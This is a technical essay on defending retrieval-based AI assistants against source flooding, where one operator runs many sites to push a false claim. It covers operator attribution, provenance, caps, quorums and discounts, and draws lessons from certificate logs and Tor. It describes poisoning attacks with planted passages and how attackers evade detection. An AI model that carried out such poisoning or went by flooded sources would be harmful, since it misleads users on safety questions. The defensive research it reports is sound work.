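Usually there is no list of right answers, and the method then starts with a guess about which sources are related. It takes a vote that discounts those sources, uses the winning values to look for shared mistakes, and repeats until the answers settle. In the paper's example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources copied a third. A simple majority vote gets three of the employers wrong. Discounting the copiers corrects two of these errors, and the method corrects the third by also giving more weight to sources that prove accurate.

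Dong and her co-authors tested the method on author lists for computer science books from 877 online bookstores. For 100 books, they checked the authors against the covers. A majority vote was right for 71, discounting likely copiers raised this to 83, and also estimating each store's accuracy raised it to 87. The fullest version of the method judged that 508 of the 2,916 pairs of stores with at least ten books in common were likely to be related. Nobody knew which stores had really copied, so the evidence that the method finds copiers is indirect.

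They also simulated attackers who tried to change one fact held by 25 other sources, only five of them independent. Attackers who copied everything from one another failed even with 1,000 sources. But six sources were enough if each copied only half its values and picked the rest at random, and four were enough if they copied 80% of their values from a source that was accurate on everything except the lie. Changing five facts with the last strategy took more than 700 sources. So the method makes it hard to change several facts but does little to stop an otherwise accurate attacker from changing one.

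The method can wrongly link honest sources that repeat a popular misconception or an outdated figure, because such errors are much more common than a random wrong value. Dong and colleagues offer an adjustment for this. The method's need for overlapping records is a larger obstacle on the open web. If six review sites cover only one filter, their records overlap only on the fact in dispute.

### Ownership, servers and tracking codes

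To find a common operator, a defender can start with company registers and the ownership statements on news sites. These records identify newspaper groups, which have little reason to hide their ownership. Sharing within such groups was the second most common cause of copying in the news sample. The records seldom identify M, who can leave the ownership page blank or register each site under a different name. The defender then has to look for traces M left while building the sites.

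VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) shows how the French agency followed such traces from one French-language site of the Pravda network to a total of 193 sites.

1. Four other sites had similar names. They shared a server address, page structure, design and outgoing links with the French site, and all five began publishing in the same week.
2. The design resembled that of local news sites for Russian speakers in Ukraine. A search for an unusual string, "ZOV", in the source code of such pages turned up 41 of them. They used the same browser-tab icon as the first five.
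3. The 41 sites had server addresses in one small range. VIGINUM tried all the addresses in that range and found the one that really served the French site.
4. The server addresses then led to 147 older sites with a common layout, some going back to 2013.

VIGINUM concluded "with a high degree of confidence" that the first two groups used the same infrastructure. Registration times also suggested links between sites. On one day in 2013, 25 of the sites were registered less than three minutes apart, and on one day in 2018, 30 were created within a few minutes.

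None of this identified the people involved. The second part of VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) used archived copies of the oldest sites to look for them. Some footers credited TigerWeb, a web company in Crimea, with development and technical support, and even older ones gave its head's email address. By 2024 the live pages no longer showed TigerWeb's logo or the address, so a defender who looked only at current pages would have missed both.

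VIGINUM confirmed that TigerWeb created and ran the sites. It also noticed similarities to Inforos, a network that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence, including similar bursts of new sites, but it treated a link between the two as a hypothesis. It did not know on whose behalf TigerWeb might be working, so the party that decides what the sites say is still unknown. Even so, knowing that one party runs all 193 sites is enough for a defender to stop counting them separately.

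A year later, DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), an investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found that the network had grown to several hundred sites and that forensic analysis still linked it to TigerWeb.

Infrastructure evidence can wrongly group unrelated customers of the same supplier. TigerWeb also builds sites for restaurants, sports organisations, medical firms and transport companies, and puts its logo in their footers. Grouping sites by that logo would put these businesses in the same group as the propaganda network. Large hosting companies and popular page templates create the same problem on a bigger scale, so a match on a feature should count for much less if thousands of unrelated sites share it.

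Advertising and analytics codes are often better evidence. A site that carries Google's advertisements includes an identifier for the account that receives the money. *Leveraging Google's Publisher-specific IDs to Detect Website Administration* (2022) used these identifiers to group sites under common administration, and linked sites across subsidiaries that appear to be separate companies. The method covers only Google's services and sometimes mistakes other strings for identifiers. A shared code may also mean only that two sites use the same advertising intermediary, and the intermediary business has grown rapidly.

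The attacker can avoid most of these signals by using a different host, template, registrar and advertising account for each site, or by carrying no advertisements. Each precaution makes it more expensive to add another site that appears to have a separate operator. An attacker can also fake a connection to someone else's site. M could paste the testing laboratory's analytics code into its own pages so that a poorly designed system groups the laboratory with M. Signals that only the site's real operator controls, such as the server it runs on, are safer than anything a page contains.

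Publication times are weaker evidence. Metales and colleagues suggest that copies may follow their original within hours, though they did not test this. But separate newsrooms also publish within minutes of each other when an embargo ends, and an attacker can wait a few days before posting the next review.

### Declared and signed provenance

All the signals so far require investigation, which would be unnecessary if every claim came with a record of its origin and how it was passed on. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) proposes such a record for AI systems that pass information from one program to another. The proposal is modelled on the method Muslim scholars developed to judge sayings attributed to the Prophet Muhammad. They recorded the full chain of people who had passed on each saying and graded every person in it.

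In Raja's version, the chain might consist of a web page, the program that extracted its text, the model that summarised it and the model that wrote the answer. The whole chain gets the grade of its weakest link, and a gap lowers that grade. Separate chains that lead to the same claim can raise it again. The claim itself is checked separately, since a reliable chain can still pass on a mistake.

Raja tested the scheme on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, and it held back every claim that had passed through a rejected link. When the system had to infer the links' grades by checking their output, it graded three of four correctly. It could not grade the link with the most faults, because that link appeared too rarely. That is worrying for a defence against flooding, because M's sites would also be new and rare. Raja does not cover links that secretly cooperate or cryptographic proof that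 the records are genuine.

A digital signature would supply part of that proof. It can show that the holder of a certain key published a text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that two keys belong to different people. M can therefore sign six reviews with six keys as easily as it can buy six domains. Signed records help mainly when the publisher is honest, as when a newspaper marks a story as agency copy. If many publishers did this, a defender could merge dozens of outlets' copies of an agency story without comparing any text. But while most honest pages lack such records, a defender can infer little from a missing one.

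A statement that lowers a source's own weight is also more believable than one that raises it. A site gains nothing by falsely labelling its article a reprint, so a builder can accept that label without checking it, but a claim to have run an independent test needs outside confirmation.

### Asking a language model to trace a claim

A language model can read a set of pages and identify which ones rely on the same study or interview, even if the wording, names and figures differ. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) calls that study or interview an evidence root. The paper examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had already passed a check of the final answer. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several URLs that traced back to one root.

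To test whether models can judge this, they built 1,160 examples from real searches. For each, a judge answers up to six questions in order, starting with whether the main claim has a relevant citation. The third is whether the sources behind that claim have at least two independent roots, and the later ones are about conflicts between sources. A four-billion-parameter model trained for the task reached the right final result in 83.9% of the examples, but that figure covers all the questions together rather than independence alone.

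Human experts had to correct the reference answers. Three leading models helped check the examples, and the experts then read 1,718 examples that had passed the first model's check. They discarded 332, about 19%, because they disagreed with the verdicts. So even strong models are not yet reliable on such questions, although the figure covers all six questions and the examples were deliberately difficult.

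The judge receives each page's title, site, address, date, text and authority rating. It can detect that two articles quote the same press release, but not that two sites share a server or an owner. It would miss the connection between M's reviews if each described its own home test. The model's list of roots is more useful as a set of leads, because it names the study or statement that each page supposedly relies on, and a program can then look for it.

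Academic papers are an easier case because authors, employers and citations are public. *AutoVerifier* (Du, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to rate each source's independence as high, medium or low from these records. In its one worked case, a disputed claim of a speed advantage in quantum computing, the system collected four supporting papers from the company behind the claim, each sharing at least four of six authors with the original paper. The critical material came from other groups. One case gives little evidence of how often the ratings are right.

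### Merging the signals into operator groups

Investigators of influence campaigns also have to combine several kinds of weak clues. NATO's framework for attributing such campaigns separates technical evidence (servers and domains), behavioural evidence (how accounts act) and contextual evidence (what they say and whom it serves), and includes a statement of confidence. A builder can follow a similar procedure to judge whether sources share an operator or an origin.

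1. Decide what counts as one source, which is usually a whole news site but a single account on an open forum.
2. Keep separate records for operator, provider and origin. Similar text is evidence of a common origin, and a shared server or advertising account is evidence of a common operator.
3. Remove boilerplate, then compare wording, names and figures. Use embedding similarity and a language model's judgment only to choose pairs for closer inspection, since both flag honest pages on the same topic.
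4. Look up declared owners, and accept a declaration that two sites belong together if both sites make it.
5. Collect the technical signals for each site, including archived pages. For every signal, use sites with known owners to estimate how often it matches when two sites have the same operator and how often when they don't. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the factor by which a match multiplies the odds.
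6. Multiply the starting odds by these factors, counting related signals once. Sites on one server will also share a network and a hosting company, and treating those as three separate clues repeats the mistake of counting copies as confirmations.
7. Compare a new site with the whole group before adding it, so that one odd match cannot join two large groups.
8. Store the probability, the reasons and the date with each link, and check again when a site moves or changes hands.

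The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. Suppose 2% of pairs of small review sites have the same operator, which gives odds of 1 to 49. An unusual string in the page template matches in 40% of same-operator pairs and 1% of the others, so a match multiplies the odds by 40 and brings the probability of a shared operator to 45%. If 30% of same-operator pairs and 0.1% of the others were registered within the same hour, a match on that as well multiplies the odds by 300 and brings the probability to 99.6%. The template string would be useless as evidence if it came from a popular free theme.

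The probability at which to merge two sites depends on which does more harm, merging independent sites or failing to merge an attacker's. In one simulation by Metales and colleagues, raising the share of independent reports that the detector wrongly merged from 5% to 30% did not change how many copied lies phi4 accepted, but it reduced the true claims accepted from 49% to 42%. Each attacker site wrongly treated as separate gives the attacker an extra source. A system whose main risk is flooding can therefore merge at fairly low probabilities, perhaps 50%. A system that answers questions about obscure subjects, where there may be only two honest sources, should require a higher probability.

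Many pages will match no other source. The right label for them is "unknown", because not finding a connection is weak evidence of independence when the operator had reason to hide it. The label "separate" fits a site with a named owner, a long archive and a record of reporting on other subjects, but not one that appeared last month.

For the homeowner's question, the procedure might find that M registered five of the review sites within the same hour and built them from the same unusual template, and that the sixth uses the template but has a different registration date and host. The system would then record a probability of at least 99% that one operator runs the first five sites, and a 45% probability that the same operator runs the sixth. It would count the testing laboratory, the magazine and the utility as separate operators, and mark the plumber as unknown because the plumber's only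 trace is a forum account.

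## Choosing a diversity rule: caps, quorums and discounts

Once a system has grouped the retrieved pages by operator and origin, it needs a rule for using those groups to produce an answer. A cap limits how many of the retrieved pages can come from one operator, and a quorum sets how many operators must agree before the system accepts a claim. A system can also keep a single report per origin, or discount related pages by giving them less weight. Most systems will need more than one of these rules, because a cap only changes what the model reads and doesn't set a standard for accepting a claim.

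### Capping each operator's places

Under a cap of c, the system works down the ranked list, admits a page if its operator has fewer than c pages in the set already, and stops at k pages. One operator can hold at most c places, and f operators at most f × c. With k = 10 and c = 1, the homeowner's assistant keeps M's highest-ranked review and the four honest pages, then fills the other five places from rank 11 down. A cap never forces the system to refuse to answer, and the system doesn't have to work out which pages agree.

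A cap against flooding has to apply when the system fills any remaining places too, and must leave them empty if no other operator has anything relevant. *VITAL-RAG* (2026), a study of assistants that search program code, describes a quota that first takes passages from files not yet represented, then fills the remaining places with passages it had set aside. That makes sense when nobody is attacking, but for the homeowner's question it could give M all five places back, because few other pages discuss the filter.

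A cap also leaves the attacker one page, which may be enough. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2027) planted up to three passages in a set of five for each question and had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer from them. With the question and the honest evidence held fixed, the model gave the attacker's answer 48.4% of the time with one planted passage, 54.3% with two and 57.8% with three. Cutting three planted passages to one would lower the attack's success rate by only about nine percentage points with this model.

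Their own defence deletes the tightest cluster of similar, relevant passages. On questions where at least one planted passage had reached the model, it reduced attack success from 57.6% to 16.7%. Attack success was 48.8% when they kept the cluster's most central passage, and 45.3% when they also refilled from lower ranks. Refilling worked much better when they deleted the whole cluster and the lower ranks held none of the attacker's pages. It then raised the share of correct answers from 21.0% to 40.2% among questions the attack had won. So if a system can identify a flood with high confidence, it should drop the whole group of pages and refill from other operators, while a cap of one page suits groups that may be honest.

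### Keeping one report per origin

Under this rule, only one page counts from each group that derives from the same observation or document. It is the natural rule for news, where copying is routine. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) found that an average of 22.4 publishers carried each passage that AI answers cited, and that only 27.2% of passages had a single publisher. The single-publisher share was 10.5% for news and 49.3% for commentary. Removing the duplicates cut the text that the model had to process and write by 52.3%.

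In the most direct test of this rule, which used 15,084 real news articles, Metales and colleagues showed the model only the earliest report from each detected group of copies. A true claim had one, two or three independent origins. A lie either had one origin and at least ten copies, or came from two outlets that told it without copying each other. The table gives the percentage of claims each method accepted, including a rule that only requires two groups to agree.

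| Method | True claims | Copied lies | Reworded lies | Reworded lies with invented details | Lies from two coordinating outlets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| phi4, all reports | 51 | 57 | 67 | 67 | 62 |
| phi4, one report per group | 49 | 9 | 14 | 34 | 61 |
| Llama 3.2, all reports | 34 | 56 | 62 | 62 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2, one report per group | 24 | 7 | 9 | 25 | 30 |
| Two groups must agree, no model | 50 | 1 | 10 | 45 | 99 |

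This is a very good tradeoff for phi4, but Llama 3.2 loses many more true claims. The figures for copied lies somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers used the same text detector to find those groups of copies. The figures for reworded lies don't have this problem. But even when given every report, phi4 accepted only half of the true claims, so it was a weak judge to begin with.

The rule does not specify which report to keep. Metales and colleagues kept the earliest, which is reasonable for an archive with reliable dates. On the open web, M can backdate a page, so it is better to keep the origin itself, such as the laboratory's own report, if the system can retrieve it.

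### Diversity of wording is a different thing

Many retrieval systems already have a diversity setting, usually maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein proposed in 1998. MMR picks passages one at a time and gives each remaining candidate the score

λ × (similarity to the question) − (1 − λ) × (greatest similarity to any passage already picked)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Its purpose is to avoid ten passages that repeat each other. Nothing in the formula refers to who wrote a passage.

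A similarity discount can even favour the attacker. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the system has already picked the laboratory's page. The city utility's page has a similarity of 0.80 to the question, but also 0.80 to the laboratory's page, because both describe their lead tests in standard phrases. Its score is therefore 0. M's next review has a similarity of 0.85 to the question, and its highest similarity to any page already picked is only 0.60, because M deliberately wrote it differently. Its score is 0.125, so the system picks it over the utility's page.

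In the test by Li and colleagues, MMR and near-duplicate removal each left attack success at 54% or higher, against 57.6% with no defence. That fits Lee and Kim's finding that reworded passages produced the attacker's answer far more often than identical ones did, since MMR also favours reworded passages over identical ones. Requiring diverse topics is no better, because M can write separate reviews of the filter's price, installation and taste, and mention in each that it removes lead.

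The two kinds of rule are easy to confuse because they perform similarly when nobody is attacking. In the code-search study, MMR and the file quota both found about 64% of the relevant items within the first five results. A builder who compares them only on ordinary questions could conclude they are interchangeable.

### The quorum condition

Under a quorum of q, the system accepts a claim only if at least q separate operators support it. Let f be the number of apparently separate operators that the attacker controls, and h the number of honest operators in the retrieved set that state the right answer.

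1. All f of the attacker's operators can support the false claim. The system accepts it if f is at least q, so q must be greater than f.
2. The attacker's operators won't support the right answer, so only the h honest ones do. The system accepts it only if h is at least q, so q must not be greater than h.
3. A quorum therefore works if and only if f < q ≤ h.
4. If f is equal to h or larger, no such q exists. Any quorum that the honest operators can reach is one that the attacker can reach too.

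Distributed computing researchers use the lower half of this condition. In *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults* (2026), up to t participants may misbehave in any way, so a participant counts a reported state only when t + 1 distinct senders back it. At least one of those senders must be correct.

Honest web operators can also be wrong. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) considers participants who follow the rules but make mistakes of judgment. If e honest operators repeat the false claim, the condition becomes f + e < q ≤ h. The paper also proves when a quorum stops two conflicting claims from both passing. Any two groups of q participants out of N share at least 2q − N members. If that overlap is larger than f, it includes an honest participant, who would have had to endorse both claims. With five operators and one attacker, this requires a quorum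 of four. A retrieval system doesn't strictly need this guarantee, because it has all the pages in one place and can decline to answer when both claims reach the quorum.

A defender usually doesn't know f or h exactly. Setting q equal to h resists the most attackers, but then missing even one honest page in the search blocks the right answer. M can cause the search to miss honest pages by filling the retrieved set, so the defender should apply the cap before the quorum.

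The condition also gives a rough price for an attack. Let s again be the cost of one more unlinked operator, and V what the attacker expects to gain from a false answer. Reaching the quorum costs q × s, so flooding doesn't pay if q is greater than V/s. Suppose s is $300. If V is $1,000, a quorum of four is enough, and four honest operators can just reach it. If V is $5,000, the quorum would have to be 17, which the honest pages can't reach. (V covers every question that the same sites can influence. An attacker who reuses six sites for fifty products spreads the cost across all of them.)

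The last row of the news table shows a quorum of two without any model. It kept out nearly all the copied lies but accepted nearly all the lies from two coordinating outlets, where f was 2. Its performance on copies depends heavily on the detector. In an earlier simulation by Metales and colleagues, the detector missed 8% of copies, and the same quorum accepted 57% of the copied lies. One missed copy was enough to reach the quorum, so an attacker gains by sending more copies.

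### Counting the water-filter pages

The table shows how the count for the homeowner's question depends on what the defender has linked. The lower half assumes that the magazine, the utility and the plumber have all reprinted one agency story, so the honest side has two origins, that story and the laboratory's own test.

| Basis of the count | Removes lead | Does not remove lead | Quorums that work |
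| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pages | 6 | 4 | None |
| Operators, all six reviews linked | 1 | 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Operators, five reviews linked | 2 | 4 | 3 or 4 |
| Operators, three reviews linked | 4 | 4 | None |
| Origins, all six reviews linked | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Origins, five reviews linked | 2 | 2 | None |
| Origins, three reviews linked | 4 | 2 | None |

When the defender links only three of M's reviews, those three count as one operator and the other three count separately, so the two sides tie at four. The reprints make the honest side much more fragile. With five of M's reviews linked, the right answer leads four to two by operator but only ties by origin. If the agency story turns out to describe the laboratory's test, the honest side has one origin, and even a perfect grouping of M's sites gives a tie at one.

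A real system doesn't know who is honest, so it has to merge any pages that share an operator or an origin, whichever claim they support. Counting the honest side by operator and M's side by origin is possible in this example only because the defender knows which side is which. If a real system didn't merge pages in both ways, M could publish one false test report and let six unrelated bloggers repeat it, and the copies would count as separate sources.

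The defender can also restrict the quorum to operators that it has positive reason to consider separate. The laboratory, the magazine and the utility qualify, while the plumber and all of M's sites stay "unknown". The count by operator is then three to zero, even if the defender has linked only three of M's reviews. This protects against sites that nobody has investigated yet, but it also leaves out honest newcomers.

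Grouping also decided the outcome in a study of payments for training data. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) tested a contributor who splits into three false names. Under the Shapley value, a standard method of sharing credit, the contributor's share rose to 1.60 times the honest share. Crediting correct groups instead of names brought it back to 1.00. Grouping by source label or close text similarity gave no protection, leaving the share at 1.61, except when the false names also submitted duplicates.

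### Discounts and the weight of expert sources

A quorum treats each operator as fully separate or not separate at all. A discount allows degrees. Each group of related pages gets its effective number of sources, n, instead of its page count, and each source gets a weight that depends on its reliability p:

score = sum of n × ln(p / (1 − p)) over the groups that support the claim, minus the same sum over the groups that deny it

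If the claim had even odds beforehand, its probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). The system accepts the claim above a threshold such as 90%, rejects it below 10%, and declines to answer in between.

Suppose every source has reliability p = 70%, so that ln(p / (1 − p)) is 0.85, and the defender has linked all six of M's reviews and counts them as one. With four independent honest pages, the right answer then has a probability of 93%. If three of the four pages are instead reprints whose errors correlate at 0.9, they count as about 1.07 sources and the probability drops to 71%. A quorum of two origins would still accept the answer, although the evidence is fairly weak.

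Bara offers a useful test for any such rule, which is that adding a report with no new information should leave the answer unchanged. A discount passes if it sets the correlation inside each group to 1. If the correlation is lower, each extra page counts for a little, which is right for honest reporters but wrong for M. Discounts can also be based on similarity. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) makes near-copies share weight, so that a dense cluster can't overwhelm distant opinions. Bara points out that this solves a different problem, because similarity doesn't establish where reports came from.

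Discounts are older than language models, and *Data Fusion* (2015) takes the same approach as the bookstore study by Dong and colleagues. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) tested several such methods by adding sources one at a time. On one collection, most methods got worse when low-quality copiers were added after the ninth source. Three stayed roughly level, including the one that ignores copied values.

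The weights matter because a plain count lets many weak sources outvote one good one. A laboratory that is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and a casual reviewer who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so the laboratory outweighs seven independent reviewers combined. A quorum of two would accept a claim made by two reviewers, which has a 69% chance of being right, and reject a claim made by the laboratory alone, which has a 95% chance. Language models don't reliably correct for this, since Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could reverse a model's preference for the more credible source.

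Wu proves that adding up weights ranks cases by probability only if each weight is proportional to its source's log-odds contribution. Hand-set weights can put the sources in the right order and still misrank the cases. Wu's own system at Atlassian uses hand-set weights, and the discount he proposes for sources with a shared origin has not been tested. He recommends applying it within each group, because a single discount across all sources would also penalise the independent ones.

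An attacker can exploit reliability scores by copying accurate facts for months to build a good record and then telling one lie, as the simulated attackers of Dong and colleagues did. A safer rule takes weights from something outside the system's own records, such as a laboratory's accreditation, and limits how high any weight can go.

### What the rules cost

Every rule here discards some honest evidence. The cluster filter of Li and colleagues reduced accuracy on questions without an attack from 32.8% to 19.2%. In 80% of the questions it harmed, all the supporting passages came from a single source and the filter deleted them together. A cap discards less, but it still drops the second and third passages from a long laboratory report, which may contain the test conditions. A system can avoid this by capping claims instead of passages, so that it can read any amount of the report but counts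 the laboratory only once.

Small publishers lose most when the grouping relies on technical data. If a system groups by domain or server, forty independent bloggers on one platform share a single place, while a newspaper chain with forty domains may get many. A two-level cap, such as one place per account and three per platform, is fairer, but it is also weaker because accounts cost almost nothing. Rules about origin can also shift money between publishers. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* compared ways of sharing the value of a cited passage among its publishers. Equal shares gave premium publishers 41.9% of the total, and crediting by provenance gave them 46 to 50%, depending on how the timestamps were interpreted.

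Under a quorum rule, the system refuses to answer when there are too few independent sources, even if those sources are honest. In the news simulation, a quorum of two accepted 80% of true claims when a fifth of those claims had a single origin, 50% when half did, and 22% when four fifths did. A quorum therefore gives the most protection in data voids, but it also leaves the most questions unanswered there.

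Refusals can also make a defence look better than it is. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested defences for an assistant that answers questions about building regulations. Six of seven configurations met the target for attack success, but one layer of defence did so by refusing most questions, which lowered accuracy on clean questions by 58 to 74 points. Another layer excluded the planted text and still answered nearly every question. Attack success alone can't distinguish these layers, because a refusal lowers it as much as a correct answer does.

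Before refusing, a system can search again. Repeating the question tends to bring back more of the attacker's pages, so the new query should look for a fact that would settle the dispute, such as the filter's certification record. *Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026) tested this on 48 invented cases in which coordinated false pages dominated the first results and an official record existed further down. With two extra searches, its method answered 45 correctly and refused the other three. Ordinary follow-up queries from the same model got 38 right. Of two defences that used only the first set of pages, one answered wrongly in all 48 cases, and the other answered wrongly in 24 and refused in 24.

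The deciding record always existed in these cases, which is often untrue on the web, and the false pages were not written to anticipate the new queries. The better method also produced nearly twice as much text as the ordinary one. Still, a wrong answer about lead would be worse than the burden of two more searches.

### Matching the rule to the question

The right quorum depends on how many independent sources usually exist for that kind of question and on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The numbers in this table are starting points that follow from the arguments above, and no experiment has tested them.

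| Kind of question | Rule | If the evidence falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official facts, such as a fee or the text of a law | Read the issuing body's own page, with no quorum | Say that no official page turned up |
| Breaking news | One report per origin, quorum of two origins | Attribute the claim to its one origin |
| Product claims and reputations | Cap of one, quorum of two or three identified operators | Report who makes the claim, without endorsing it |
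| Health, money and safety | Cap of one, weights for expert sources, quorum of three | Search again, then decline |
| Opinions and recommendations | Cap of one per operator, no quorum | Show the few views available |
| A company's internal files | Cap per author, with only staff documents counting towards a quorum | Pass the question to a person |

Official facts don't need a quorum because the issuing body is the authority on them. If an office changes a fee, its current figure should take precedence even if a hundred blogs repeat the old one. Recommendations don't need a quorum either, since there is no single right answer to protect, but they do need the cap, because source flooding can make one product look widely preferred.

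The homeowner's question is about health and safety. Three identified operators say that the filter does not remove lead, so the assistant can give that answer and cite the laboratory. If it had found only M's reviews, it would need to search for a certification record and then decline to answer.

A builder could also set different quorums for the two possible answers. Wrongly trusting the filter may lead someone to drink lead, which is worse than buying another filter unnecessarily, so "removes lead" could require three operators and "does not remove lead" just one. But a rival manufacturer could then discredit a good filter with a single false page. The lower quorum should therefore be at least two where competitors have a motive to attack each other, as they do with most products.

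## How operator-diversity rules have worked in web search, certificates, Tor and Bitcoin

For years, web search, browser security, the Tor anonymity network and Bitcoin have limited how much one party can contribute. Each system has its own way of determining which participants are separate while others try to evade the limit, and most of the known failures come from that step.

### Google's limit on results from one site

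Searchers had complained that four or five of the top ten results sometimes came from one domain. In June 2019 Google announced a change that usually limits each site to two listings in the top results, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search update aims to show more diverse results*. Google said it might still show more when its systems found them especially relevant. It generally treats subdomains as part of the main site, according to Search Engine Journal, so moving pages to a subdomain usually doesn't avoid the limit.

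Google introduced the limit to make results more varied, and like any rule that counts domains, it offers little protection against flooding. Even under a strict limit of two results per domain, M could fill all ten places with five domains. The exception for relevance is reasonable in a search engine but dangerous in a defence, because on an obscure question the attacker's site may look like the most relevant one available.

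### Certificate logs with different operators

When a browser opens an encrypted connection, the website presents a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that vouches that the site's encryption key belongs to its domain. If an authority gives a certificate to an impostor, the real owner may never find out. Certificate Transparency addresses this with public logs. A log that accepts a certificate returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish it, and domain owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. A dishonest log operator could sign the promise and hide the certificate, so browsers require promises from more than one operator.

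Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires a certificate that carries its own timestamps to have two if it is valid for up to 180 days and three if it is valid longer. At least two must come from logs run by different operators, and Chrome refuses certificates that fall short. Chrome treats operators as different if they have separate entries in a list that Google publishes. If a log changes hands, Chrome attributes each timestamp to whoever ran the log on the day the timestamp was issued. A retrieval system also needs to record when websites change owners, because an attacker can buy an established website, and the old owner's record is not evidence about the new owner.

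To join Chrome's list of Certificate Transparency log operators, an applicant files a public application and asserts that it is organisationally independent of every existing operator. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* provides for tests of a log's behaviour before and after admission, and lets Chrome remove a log at any time and for any reason. The tests don't cover independence, so Google relies largely on the applicant's word. But the applicant makes the claim publicly and would lose its place if Google found it false.

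Google at first required every certificate to appear in at least one log that it ran itself, because there were few log operators. Ristić (2022), in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*, explains that Chrome began auditing timestamps in March 2021, which adds protection whichever logs an authority uses. Only after it had this second way to catch a log that failed to record a certificate as promised did Google replace its requirement with the present two-operator rule, which applies to certificates issued from 15 April 2022.

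Certificate logs run by separate operators can still fail together. Hardenize, a security company, pointed out that a certificate authority and two log operators could collude, or that one country could compel all three if they were based there. Most logs also ran the same code, so one serious bug could compromise several. In 2020, DigiCert reported that a flaw in Salt, a common server management tool, had exposed the signing key of one of its logs. A timestamp from a second operator doesn't protect against such a breach if that operator uses the same tool.

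### Checking a domain from several places

Certificate authorities follow a different diversity rule before they issue a certificate. They check that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking it to put a random value on the website. An attacker can pass this check by diverting the authority's traffic. Internet networks use a system called BGP to tell each other which addresses they can reach, and one network can falsely announce another's addresses. *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* (Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2018) showed that this attack worked against all five of the largest authorities.

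If the false route announcement is exactly as specific as the real one, it usually captures traffic from only part of the internet, and a check from outside that part still reaches the real site. Certificate authorities and browser makers adopted this defence in 2024 through the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3*, with no votes against. The ballot cites attacks that had already used false routes to obtain certificates and impersonate websites.

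The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* now require checks from the certificate authority's main location and at least four remote ones, rising to five on 15 December 2026. Remote locations must be at least 500 km apart, and those that agree with the main location must fall within the regions of at least two regional internet address registries. They may not share a cache of address lookups, because an attacker who corrupted the cache through one location would fool them all. One remote location may disagree if there are two to five, and two may disagree if there are six or more.

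If a certificate authority checks from a main location and four remote ones, an attacker has to fool the main location and three of the remote ones. With either five or six remote locations, it has to fool four of them. Adding a sixth therefore gives the attacker another location to try without requiring it to fool more of them. A retrieval system has the same problem if it reads more pages without raising its quorum.

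Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues, in *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?* (2023), measured how much Let's Encrypt, a large free certificate authority, benefits from checking domain control from several locations. Their resilience score is roughly the share of possible attacking networks that would fail against a domain. The median was 76% with one location and 88% with the several that Let's Encrypt used. Two more locations, in different companies' clouds, would have raised it above 97%, and requiring all locations to agree would have raised it above 99%. However, if all locations must agree, one broken location can block an honest applicant.

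The first known weakness was that the locations rely on the domain's name servers for a website's address. Dai, Shulman and Waidner (2021) found that an attacker could force Let's Encrypt to use a single name server for more than 24.53% of the domains they studied, and then attack the check through that server. They could have obtained fraudulent certificates for over 107,000 of a million domains. In slides for the security conference Black Hat, they recommended choosing both the locations and the name servers at random, so that an attacker can't predict or steer the choice.

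The Forum's members also disagreed about what the regional requirement meant. Two weeks before it took effect in March 2026, Bonjean (2026), in *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC*, asked whether the locations had to be in different regions or use addresses allocated by different registries. One participant remembered the rule as meaning the second, which would be easy to audit. Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt and Birge-Lee defended the first, because routes depend much more on where a machine is than on who allocated its address. Birge-Lee added that locations run by a single cloud company are diverse enough to defend against these attacks if they are physically far apart.

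Distance therefore matters more than ownership for false routes, but ownership matters more for source flooding. M gains nothing by putting its six sites in six countries unless the defender groups sites by location. A diversity rule has to count whatever the attacker would find hard to multiply, which depends on the attack.

### Tor's declared families and the KAX17 relays

Tor hides which websites a person visits by passing their traffic through a circuit of relays, normally three, run by volunteers. The operator of the first relay can see the user's address, and the operator of the last can see the destination. Someone who ran both could link the two by comparing when traffic passes through each relay.

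Tor Project's *Path selection and constraints* bars two relays from sharing a circuit if they belong to the same declared family or network range. For IPv4 addresses, the default range is a /16, a block of 65,536 addresses that begin with the same two numbers. Two relays are in the same family if each lists the other, or if both prove membership with a shared family key, a method that reached a stable release in 2026.

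If Tor accepted one-sided family declarations, an attacker could run three relays and declare one of them to be in a family with every relay on the network except the other two. Anyone who chose that relay would then have to complete the circuit with the other two. Palmer (2023) explains in *MyFamily* that this attack fails because the honest relays don't list the attacker's relay in return. A retrieval system that accepted one-sided links could be attacked in the same way. M could claim to own the testing laboratory, the magazine and the utility, and a cap of one page per operator would then drop two of the three.

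Declarations also became hard for honest operators to maintain. nickm (2025) reports in *Happy Families* that family lists took up about 85% of the space in the relay descriptions that users download. The lists couldn't hold every relay run by the largest operators, so nusenu, a researcher who tracks relays, warned in 2026 that people with older software might get two relays run by the same operator in one circuit.

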